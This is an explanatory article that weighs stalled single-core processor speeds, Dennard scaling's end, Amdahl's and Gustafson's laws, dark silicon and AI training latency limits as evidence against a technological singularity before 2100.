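# Hardware stagnation as an argument against a technological singularity this century

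## The argument and what it assumes

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines smarter than people, advances too fast for people to predict or control. Forecasters who expect one this century have usually relied on the history of computing, in which the computing power a given sum buys doubled repeatedly for decades. Since about 2005, however, a single processor core, the part of a chip that works through a program one step after another, has gained little speed from one generation to the next. Chip makers have added more cores instead, and more cores need more electricity. Some writers conclude from this, and from apparent reversals in aerospace and energy, that a singularity is unlikely before 2100.

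Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "singularity" means, and people have used the word for rather different things.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, though he did not use the word "singularity". He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any human being at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so this machine could design a better one than people could, and the better one could do the same again. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, identifies that passage as the crux of the idea. Good's argument does not require faster chips, because the machine could improve its successors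 by finding better algorithms for the same hardware.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He defined it by its effect on foresight, as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" (quoted in Jack Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He thought any greater-than-human intelligence would bring it about, and said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. Hardware matters more to his argument than to Good's. His essay listed symptoms that would suggest no singularity was coming, including hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s. He thought this might happen because chip design became too complex to automate, but it was heat that stopped clock speeds from rising. Still, a sceptic can fairly point out that one of Vinge's own warning signs appeared roughly on time.

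The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence by about 2045. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* sets these dates beside the older definitions. Kurzweil based his predictions on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of tools helps to build the next, so capability grows exponentially and the rate of growth tends to rise. In his account, any one technology starts slowly, improves steeply and then levels off, but another takes over before overall progress slows much.

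The argument depends mostly on that last clause. *Singularity review repost* (2012), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, describes Kurzweil's reply to people who thought that chips had only a few generations of progress left, enough for perhaps a 100-fold gain in computing power. He argued that transistors had replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits had replaced separate transistors, so devices based on quantum effects would continue the trend through most of this century, well past the point at which a computer could emulate the functions of a brain. The essay adds, crediting Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, that the chip industry's plans had never reached more than two or three generations ahead. The lack of longer-term plans is therefore poor evidence that progress will stop.

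In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually flattens, and that Kurzweil expects present trends to continue more or less unabated until they reach fundamental physical limits. Aaronson is less optimistic, but the reasons he gives there are human malice, stupidity and greed, which have little to do with chips.

Kurzweil's account depends more directly on better hardware than the other two do. But he extrapolated computing per dollar, which can keep rising even if individual cores stop getting faster.

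One further version does depend on speed, and almost nothing else. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and philosophers now call it the speed explosion. Suppose that processor speed doubles every two years while human engineers do the designing. Now hand the work to machines that think at human level and run on those same processors. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of design work takes one year by the calendar, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

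2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which the speed would be infinite on paper. (In practice physics would intervene long before.) The sum is finite only because the waits keep shrinking. If each doubling needs *r* times as much design work as the one before, each wait is *r*/2 times the previous wait, and the series converges only when *r* is less than 2.

A stall in core speed is a serious objection to this version, because doubling the number of machines adds designers without making any of them think faster. But even this objection has a gap, because a mind that does many small calculations at once, as the brain does, can also think faster with more processors, until the steps that must happen in sequence limit its speed.

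### A few terms

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern processor contains billions of them. Engineers group transistors into cores, each of which can carry out its own stream of instructions. A core works in time with a clock, whose rate is measured in gigahertz, or billions of cycles per second. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law doesn't cover speed, but people came to treat it as a promise of speed because transistor counts and speed rose together for decades. That ended around 2005, when Dennard scaling, the rule that connected them, failed.

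The usual unit of computing work in AI is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is an addition or a multiplication. A count of FLOPs doesn't depend on the order in which a machine does them. Ten thousand cores each doing a billion operations a second deliver the same total as ten cores each doing a trillion. The two machines are about equally good at a job that splits into independent pieces, but the ten fast cores finish a long chain of steps about a thousand times sooner if each step needs the result of the last.

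### The premises

Assembled from the several writers who hold parts of it, the argument runs like this:

1. A singularity requires computing power, or technology generally, to keep growing fast.
2. The speed of a single core has almost stopped growing.
3. Adding cores can make up for this only at a rising cost in energy.
4. Other fields, aerospace and energy among them, have in some respects gone backwards, so nobody should take continued progress for granted.
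5. A singularity before 2100 is therefore unlikely.

The second premise is widely accepted, at least for ordinary processors. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers is also pessimistic about the specialised chips that train AI. But the first premise is about total computing power, and the second covers only one way of supplying it. The two connect only if a singularity needs fast cores in particular, or if no other source of computing can replace them.

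The third premise rules out adding more cores as another source of growth in computing. More cores use more electricity if each operation needs as much energy as before. If the energy per operation keeps falling, the same electricity can power more operations every year, and a stalled clock rate matters much less. Nobody disputes that cores use power, but the premise also requires energy efficiency to improve too slowly to sustain growth in computing, and electricity supply to grow too slowly to cover the difference.

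The argument shifts from engineering to analogy in its fourth premise, which the blog post *Why did growth slow after 1973?* states compactly. According to the post, people solve the easy problems first and quickly, and progress slows when only the hard ones are left. Its main example is rocketry, where humanity went from no satellites to a Moon landing in a few years because the hard part, developing a powerful enough fuel, was already done. It argues that there has been no real innovation in fuel since the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the Apollo crews, and that the world's launch capacity is arguably worse than in 1969. Jonathan Huebner, Theodore Modis and Magnus Vinding have made similar claims about innovation as a whole.

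These examples show that a technology can improve very fast for decades and then stop, or even lose ground, which refutes the idea that acceleration is a law of nature. Concluding that computing will also stop requires assuming that whatever held back rockets applies to computing too, which the examples do not establish by themselves.

Software does not appear in any of the five premises. If better algorithms can let a machine achieve more on the same chips, then the first premise is true only in its looser form, about "technology generally", and premises 2 and 3 are not relevant to that form.

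### Later, or not this century

The argument from hardware stagnation has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a singularity will come later, or unfold more slowly, than people who extrapolated the trends of the 1990s expected. In the strong version, it will not come this century.

Crawshaw (2016), in *Limits of Superintelligence*, argues for the weak conclusion. He ties machine intelligence to the number of transistors at work, or more precisely to the number of times they switch. By 2016 he thought it safe to assume that Moore's law had ended. But he still expected transistor counts and machine intelligence to keep rising, because better layouts of hardware and software would bring at least another century of improvement and there were economic reasons to go on building computers. On his account, the end of Moore's law removes a side benefit, which was that each year a joule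 of energy could run more transistors and so support more machine intelligence. Without that yearly gain, he argues, AI progress slows "significantly" but continues.

AI progressed far faster in the decade after Crawshaw wrote than in the decade before. The slowdown he expected had therefore not shown up in AI itself by 2026, whether because the hardware kept improving or because developers found other things to scale. This does not refute the link he drew between energy and intelligence.

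The argument as usually stated has no numbers, and it needs them to get from the weak conclusion to the strong one. About 74 years remain until 2100. If computing power doubles every two years, it will double 37 times by then and grow by a factor of more than 100 billion. Doubling every four years gives growth of about 370,000 times, and doubling every ten years only about 170 times. Whether any of these is enough depends on how far today's machines are from whatever a singularity requires, which nobody knows. A hundredfold gap would close this century even at the slowest of these rates. A millionfold gap would close in about 2066 with two-year doublings and just after 2100 with four-year doublings. A slowdown is therefore a reason to expect a singularity next century instead of this one only for people who already think the gap is large.

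Whether slower progress rules out a singularity depends on the definition. *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, requires AI to become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within months, or years at most. A climb spread over sixty years would not meet that standard, even if it produced the same machines. Under Thorstad's definition, then, a sceptic may only have to show that progress will be slower. Under Good's, where each machine designs a better one, a slow process would still count.

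### An exchange on LessWrong

An early and unusually direct version of the hardware argument appeared in a 2011 comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. A sceptical member pointed out that nobody can prove a singularity will never happen, and asked believers what would count as evidence against one if the existing record does not.

Another member answered in earnest, with a list of the advantages that digital minds might have over people and, for each, the finding that would tell against it. The list runs close to the categories that Kaj Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveys, among them greater serial speed (doing one step after another faster) and greater parallel speed (doing more at once). The sceptic went through it item by item. These are the entries that bear on computing:

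| Possible advantage | What would count against it | The sceptic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw processing power | The brain already works near the physical limits | It is not many orders of magnitude away from them |
| Serial speed | Engineers can no longer increase it | They reached that point some years ago |
| Parallel power | A mind that already matches the brain's parallel power gains nothing from more | People can always find uses for more |
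| Better algorithms | The brain's algorithms leave no room for improvement | Better ones exist, but finding them is hard for people and machines alike |
| Copying minds | There is too little computing power to run many copies | True at first; computing gets cheaper, but that takes time |

The second row summarises the stagnation argument. The list's author had tried to answer it in advance, writing that a critic would have to show both a trend towards parallel hardware and some deep physical limit that permanently holds down serial speed. The sceptic thought this unfair, because nobody can prove that serial speed will never rise again, and if believers insist on such proof, no observations could ever count against them.

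The sceptic is right about proof. Evidence can fall well short of proof and still move a reasonable person. How far it should move them depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(stall, if a singularity is coming) ÷ P(stall, if none is coming).

Someone who thinks a singularity needs fast cores might give a stall a 30% chance of happening in a world headed for one and a 90% chance otherwise. The stall then divides their odds of a singularity by three, so a starting probability of 50% should fall to 25%. But if cores were going to hit their heat limit around 2005 whatever the future held, the two chances are equal and the stall should not change anyone's estimate. Most of the disagreement is about which of these descriptions is closer to the truth, and the sceptic's own answer in the third row, that more parallel power is always useful, favours the second.

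A third forum member, also doubtful about a singularity, agreed that chip makers already earned most of their money from efficiency and parallelism. But this commenter thought both sides were wrong to focus on computing resources, which were mostly irrelevant, and that believers had to show that a machine could repeatedly improve itself and speed up the discovery of things nobody yet knew to look for.

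The sceptic made a fuller case in an earlier post, which introduces the aerospace comparison. Its central claim is that each doubling of resources produces about the same increase in capability. A chess program gains roughly the same number of rating points every time its computing power doubles. From the first liquid-fuelled rockets to Apollo, each real advance needed ten times the energy of the last, and the labour grew to match. If this pattern holds generally, capability climbs steadily only while inputs grow exponentially, and it slows as soon as their growth slows. This gives premise 1 a mechanism it otherwise lacks. On this view, a hardware stall should lead to a slowdown, which is again the weak conclusion.

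### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several technology leaders said that the singularity had begun or nearly begun. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. In a podcast released three days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity". TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* report all three statements. On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said "the singularity is here" at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports his remark.

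Neither Musk's post nor Altman's remark defined the singularity. Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the chief executives has ever defined it. Altman came nearest in a June 2025 essay. Shivam notes that Altman wrote there of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code entirely by itself. The larval version is an early form of Good's loop, with people still involved. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that even Altman thinks the threshold has been crossed, since Altman himself forecasts that AI will do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Hassabis called the current progress in AI agents a dress rehearsal.

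Clark used Vinge's definition of the singularity, with an emphasis on pace. On this definition, AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. This is easier to meet than Good's definition, because a machine can speed up science without designing its successor. As evidence, Clark cited the year's results in mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics. Shivam gives an example from July, when Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for decades. Clark also accepted one of the sceptics' main observations, that research productivity in most countries has been falling for half a century, but he thinks AI has begun to reverse the decline.

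All four men run or helped found companies that sell AI, which is a reason to judge their claims by the evidence they give. But if Clark has read that evidence correctly, the acceleration Vinge described began about twenty years after core speeds levelled off, and premise 2, though true, made no difference to the outcome.

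## Why processor clock speeds stopped rising

The second premise is that single cores have almost stopped getting faster. This happened quite suddenly around 2004, after clock rates had risen for more than thirty years. The first microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors and ran at 740 kilohertz, or 740,000 cycles a second, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018). Intel's 8088 ran at 5 megahertz in 1979. In 2004 Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz, more than 750 times as fast as the 8088, as Gruener notes in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*.

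### Intel's change of plan

Intel had expected clock speeds to rise much further. In 2002 it demonstrated a Pentium 4, its main desktop processor, at 4.7 GHz, and talked of taking the underlying design to "the 10 GHz space". According to a later comparison by AnandTech, a hardware review website, the Pentium 4's clock rate doubled from 1.5 to 3.06 GHz in the two years to November 2002, but had reached only 3.8 GHz two and a half years later. Its score on a standard integer benchmark rose 108% in the first period and 43% in the second.

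In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. It brought forward its first dual-core chips instead, as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency processors with Intel's new 90-nanometre process. Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to a New York Times report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (2004).

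On 14 October Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4. The Register (2004) described this as a delay and predicted that Intel would probably cross 4 GHz in 2006, which it did not. *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips* (London, 2004) called it the end of a 30-year strategy for making computers faster, which has proved more accurate. Two decades later, a few desktop chips reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts. That is about 63% above Intel's 2004 figure, an increase that would have taken about a year and a half at the old pace.

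Thompson (2020), in slides for a conference on technology and declining economic dynamism, shows how far processor speeds fell behind their earlier trend. Processors went from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002, a 120-fold rise in 17 years. At that rate, a 2018 chip would have run at about 270 GHz. The actual chip on the slide has six cores at 4 GHz each, which is 24 GHz even if their speeds are added together.

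### Single-core performance

A core can also get faster by doing more in each cycle, so the clock rate alone overstates the stall. The usual source for measured performance is a textbook by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson. Its figures come from the SPEC integer benchmarks, a set of ordinary programs that testers run on every new processor. The table lists the growth rates from the chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) and the doubling times those rates imply.

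| Period | Clock rate, growth per year | Performance, growth per year | Time for performance to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | under 15% | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | almost 40% | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | under 2% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 2% | under 12% | more than 6 years |
| 2015–2018 | under 2% | 3.5% | 20 years |

Rising clock speeds accounted for roughly four fifths of the gain in processor performance between 1986 and 2003 (on a logarithmic scale). The other fifth came from doing more work in each clock cycle, and designers continued to make gains this way for a while after clock speeds stopped rising. They enlarged the fast memory on the chip and improved the circuits that guess which instructions will come next. But a core can work on several instructions at once only if those instructions don't depend on each other, and in ordinary programs many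 do. By 2015 these gains were shrinking too.

These figures are approximate. The fastest results since 2007 come from software that automatically spreads some of the work over several cores, so the 23% for 2003–2011 probably overstates single-core growth. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia, whose company sells parallel chips, had predicted growth of 19% a year and said it had turned out closer to 5%. The 3.5% is based on only about three years of data. Some designs since 2018, including Apple's laptop processors, have done better than that, but none has come near 52%.

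Microprocessor performance per dollar, the measure Kurzweil cared about, also began to improve more slowly. According to Thompson, it improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% a year over the next four years and only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. A sceptic looking only at ordinary processors in 2013 would have had good reason to think that the law of accelerating returns had failed.

### Dennard scaling

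The cause of the stall was heat, and the physics is simple enough to work through. A transistor on a chip has to charge and discharge a small amount of capacitance each time it switches. Capacitance is the ability to store electric charge, and most of it here belongs to the wires. The energy for each switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Multiply by the number of switches per second and the result is the power:

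P = C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the frequency. (A full version has a constant in front, and a factor for how often the transistor actually switches. Neither affects what follows.)

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. That factor has typically been 1.4 per generation of chips. A transistor 1.4 times smaller in each direction takes up about half the area. Its wires are shorter, so C falls by 1.4. It also switches faster, so f can rise by 1.4. The new power is

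(C/1.4) × (V/1.4)² × (1.4 f) = P/1.4² ≈ P/2.

Each transistor uses half the power and occupies half the area. The chip therefore holds twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat than before. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, calls this constant power density a critical property underlying progress in microprocessors in *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012).

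The square on the voltage does most of the work. If the voltage stays where it is, the sum comes out differently:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls, frequency rises | Voltage fixed, frequency rises | Voltage fixed, frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | same | same |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | same |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | same | ÷ 1.4 |
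| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit of area | same | × 2 | × 1.4 |

After five generations, about a decade, the chip in the middle column would give off 32 times as much heat per square millimetre as it did at the start. Even at a constant clock speed, heat per square millimetre would rise more than fivefold. Holding clock speeds steady therefore did not solve the problem, and designers later had to leave part of each chip switched off or slowed ("dark silicon").

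By 2004, processors were close to the limit of how much heat air cooling could remove. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts that limit at about 130 watts, and the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 gave off up to 115 watts.

Chips were near the limit for two reasons, even though Dennard scaling should have kept their power constant. First, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s because the rest of the computer required it. Second, clock rates rose by almost 40% a year, when smaller transistors alone would have allowed only about 18%, or a factor of 1.4 every two years. Designers got the extra speed by dividing each instruction into more and shorter stages, like an assembly line with more stations.

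Even if Dennard scaling had continued in full, with a new generation every two years, a 3 GHz processor in 2002 would have been followed by one of about 44 GHz in 2018, far short of the 270 GHz implied by the old trend. The rest of that trend depended on ever shorter pipeline stages, and the Pentium 4, whose last version had more than thirty stages, had already taken that approach too far.

### Why the voltage could not keep falling

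A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate, the part that controls it, passes a threshold. It switches faster when the supply voltage exceeds that threshold by more. Engineers who lower the supply voltage therefore have to lower the threshold too, or the chip slows down.

But a transistor below its threshold is never completely off. A small current leaks through, and this current grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature it rises at least tenfold for every 60 millivolts. A cut of 0.3 volts would multiply it by 100,000 or more. The leak also runs all the time, whether or not the transistor is doing anything, so the formula for power needs a second term:

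P = C × V² × f + V × I,

where I is the leakage current. For decades engineers could ignore the second term. By 2004 it made up between 35% and 50% of the power of Intel's newest Pentium 4, depending on whose estimate one takes, as AnandTech reported. Lowering the voltage still reduced the first term, but only by making the second one grow.

Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate. In the most crucial places, the transistors had layers only five or six atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), which summarises the same New York Times report. "Classical scaling is dead," Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, told the newspaper.

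Intel planned to replace the insulator with a different material, which it expected to cut this second leak by a factor of more than a hundred. AnandTech concluded that leakage would not stop progress, which was right about the shrinking of transistors. But a better insulator does not solve the threshold problem. The Pentium 4 ran at roughly 1.3 volts. Eight more generations of Dennard scaling would have brought that below 0.1 volts, too little to switch an ordinary transistor cleanly on and off.

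Wires also limit clock speeds. A thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of its being shorter, so signals take about as long to cross a new chip as they took to cross the old one. Designers can break long wires into segments and boost the signal at each join, but the boosters use power. Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, also attributes the flat clock rates to transistor gates having become too narrow to switch any faster. That is hard to reconcile with the laboratory transistors of the early 2000s, which already switched at 100 GHz or more. However, hundreds of millions of transistors packed together cannot all switch that fast without overheating.

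Engineers could still make transistors smaller, which takes finer manufacturing but not a lower voltage or a faster clock. The Pentium 4 design of 2004 had 125 million transistors. By the early 2020s, according to Kressel's *The end of Moore's Law*, a chip not much larger than a thumbnail could hold 16 billion. Transistor counts had doubled seven times while clock rates hardly changed. Designers used the extra transistors for more cores and for memory, which stays fairly cool because it switches rarely. Kressel also reports an industry expectation that density will double only once in the following ten years, so optimists may not be able to rely on transistor counts either.

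### Whether AI needs fast cores

There is good evidence that processor clock speeds have stopped rising. Whether this counts against a singularity this century depends on how much of the work required for one must be done in sequence.

Some reasoning has to be done in sequence. For example, checking the tenth step of a long proof requires knowing what the ninth established. Extra cores speed up only the work that can be divided within each step, a limit quantified by Amdahl's law. A mind that could think only through a long chain of small steps on one core would have gained very little speed since about 2015.

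The human brain, the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts, runs on slow parts. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, which makes them about ten million times slower than a processor's clock, but the brain compensates by having billions of them work at once. Slow parts therefore don't rule out human-level thought, though they could still prevent thought from continually getting faster, as Solomonoff's speed explosion requires.

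Neural networks resemble the brain at least in that they can do many calculations at once. A large language model is a stack of layers, and each layer consists mostly of matrices, large grids of numbers called parameters. To train the model, a computer runs a batch of text through the stack, measures how badly the model predicted it, adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a machine can calculate every entry in the resulting grid at the same time. Thousands of chips can share the work. Some process different parts of the batch, some process different slices of a matrix, and others handle different layers, like stations on a production line.

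Two parts of the process remain serial: each layer needs the output of the one before it, and each adjustment has to finish before the next can begin. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run could get before this became an absolute barrier. They started with latency, the shortest time in which a multiplication can finish, however many chips work on it. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds on one Nvidia chip and added a similar amount for passing results between chips, for a total of 9 microseconds.

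Take a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two multiplications on the way through the stack and two on the way back, when the computer works out the adjustments. For a training run of three months, with 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch, the limit follows in a few lines:

- One adjustment takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months, or 7.9 million seconds, leaves time for about 2.2 billion adjustments.
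- Those adjustments cover about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- At the customary 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters.
- Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which comes to roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this latency wall "a sort of 'speed limit'". Extra chips would add nothing beyond it. It is the closest thing in AI training to the barrier the stagnation argument describes.

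The latency wall was also a long way off when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote. A single multiplication in a large training run then took between 1 and 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times the floor, so latency was much too small to matter. They expected an earlier problem from about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, when chips would spend more and more of their time waiting for data and each additional chip would contribute less. If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, runs would reach that point around 2027 and the latency wall around 2031.

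These limits are somewhat uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. The maximum compute varies with the square of several quantities, so modest errors in the assumptions together change it by a factor of ten or a hundred. Cutting latency to a tenth would raise the maximum a hundredfold, which the paper treats as about the most that anything like present hardware could deliver. Larger batches or models with fewer layers could raise it far more, because they reduce the number of steps that must happen in order.

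The most important open question here is probably whether larger batches work. Past a certain size, a batch contains more text than is needed to work out a good adjustment, and the extra computing is wasted. The useful size seems to grow as models improve, but researchers disagree about how quickly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, while developers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found something closer to the cube root. DeepSeek's estimate would move the point at which chips start to wait for data from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Money would probably run short well before that, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

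The 2023 essay in *Asterisk* reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, based on memory. Over twenty years the arithmetic speed of chips had grown 90,000-fold, while the rate at which they could fetch data from memory had grown only 30-fold. If training runs could not last much longer than they already did, the essay argued, the computing that went into them could grow by a factor of only 3 by 2030 and 17 by 2040. In its illustration of that world, GPT-5 arrives in 2040. By September 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra, which was then at the top of the general capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A version number does not show how much computing went into a model, but the argument had a flaw that was visible at the time. Every additional chip comes with its own memory, so a company that buys more chips also buys more total memory bandwidth. Latency is the harder limit because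 spending more money does not overcome it.

Serial speed matters more once a model is in use. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. With the same 9 microseconds and 100 blocks, a token would take at least 1.8 milliseconds, which sets a rough limit of 550 tokens a second no matter how many chips are available. Developers can raise that limit with shallower models, faster connections or methods that guess several tokens ahead. People speak two or three words a second, so a model at this limit would produce text more than a hundred times as fast as a person talks. The comparison is loose, because a token is not the same thing as a human thought.

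The stall in serial speed limits how fast an AI can work through a long chain of reasoning, and that limit will rise slowly. The number of chains that can run in parallel has no similar limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The case for a singularity therefore depends mostly on parallel computing, and on whether anyone can keep paying for the electricity it uses.

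## More cores and what they cost in energy

After 2004, chip makers still got about twice as many transistors from each new generation of manufacturing, but using them all for a single bigger core improved performance relatively little. Under Pollack's rule of thumb, a core's performance rises with the square root of the amount of circuitry in it, so doubling the circuitry makes the core only about 40% faster. The Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar, in *Thousand Core Chips* (2007), estimated that using the same circuitry for two smaller cores could raise performance by 70–80%.

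Borkar wanted many more cores. He compared three chips with the same power budget, one with 12 large cores, one with 48 medium cores and one with 144 small ones. A small core was about a third as fast as a large one, but the chip with 144 could do more than three times as much work as the chip with 12 if it had plenty of separate jobs to run. When Borkar spread one program across all the cores, the chip with 144 did worse than the chip with 12.

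Many programs do not divide into enough pieces to keep so many cores busy, and every busy core draws power. Brian, a sceptic who wrote about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum after the release of GPT-4, argues that running a calculation in parallel often just spreads the same work over more hardware, while moving data between the pieces takes extra time and electricity. Partly for this reason, he puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 5%.

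### How far a program can be split

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the serial part of a program, the part that must run in sequence, limits what extra processors can do for it. Suppose a fraction *s* of the running time on one core is serial. Adding cores shortens only the rest, so with *N* cores

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 95% of a program is parallel, 1,000 cores cut its running time to 0.05 + 0.95/1,000 = 0.05095 of the single-core time, a speed-up of about 20. With 100 cores the speed-up is already about 17, and no number of cores can raise it above 20.

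Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that hardly anybody uses a large computer this way. People who get a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and let it take as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays about the same.

Take a job that runs for an hour on 1,000 cores, with 3 minutes of serial work and 57 minutes of parallel work. One core would need 3 + 57 × 1,000 = 57,003 minutes for the same job, or about 950 hours. The speed-up is therefore 950, although serial work still takes up 5% of the hour. Gustafson's general formula is

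scaled speed-up = N + (1 − N) × s′,

where *s′* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine.

Gustafson had measurements to support this. He and his colleagues at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. By increasing the problem size with the number of processors, they achieved speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021. Major newspapers reported a breakthrough, and according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), the articles suggested that the team had disproved Amdahl's law.

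Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are consistent. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that the two formulas define the serial share differently. In the one-hour example, a single core would spend 3 of its 57,003 minutes on serial work, so the serial share in Amdahl's formula is 0.005% rather than 5%. With that figure, Amdahl's formula also gives 950. The practical question is whether the work grows with the machine. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes that some people have a problem of fixed size and only want the answer sooner.

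Gustafson's argument has mostly applied to AI developers, who used larger machines to train larger models on more text. The added work was nearly all parallel. Amdahl's formula applies when someone wants one AI to finish a given chain of reasoning sooner, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

### The dark silicon forecast

Even a program that splits perfectly across cores needs power for each core it uses. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) calculated how much performance the industry could gain by adding cores if the power per chip stayed fixed.

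The team first projected the speed and power of transistors over five generations, from 45 nanometres down to 8. One projection followed the industry's official roadmap, and another used more cautious figures from Borkar. They then collected data on 152 real processors and used the best 45-nanometre designs to estimate the least power and the least area that a core of any given speed requires. Finally, they modelled how fast chips built from such cores would run 12 test programs, which were between 75% and 99.99% parallel.

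For each generation, a computer searched through possible designs, adding cores until the chip used up its 125 watts or its 111 square millimetres, or until more cores sped up the program too little. Any area left over counted as dark silicon. The search covered chips with a few strong cores, like ordinary processors, and chips with many weak ones, like GPUs.

On the official roadmap, 21% of the chip would be dark, meaning powered off, at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8. By 2024 the best designs would run the test programs 7.9 times as fast, on average, as a four-core Intel chip of the 45-nanometre generation, a gain of 16% a year. On the cautious projections, they would be only 3.7 times as fast. Doubling performance every generation would have made them 32 times as fast. The paper's "nearly 24-fold gap" is the difference between 32 and 7.9, and the ratio is about four.

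Both power and a shortage of parallel work limited the gains. When the researchers raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still gained no more than tenfold, because they did not contain enough parallel work. When they instead made the programs 99% parallel and kept the budget at 125 watts, most gained only about 15-fold.

GPU-like chips did worse than ordinary ones in the forecast, with an average gain of 2.7 times. But the team also tried ray tracing, a graphics task made up of many independent calculations. The best chip for that task had 4,864 cores, and only 8% of the chip was dark.

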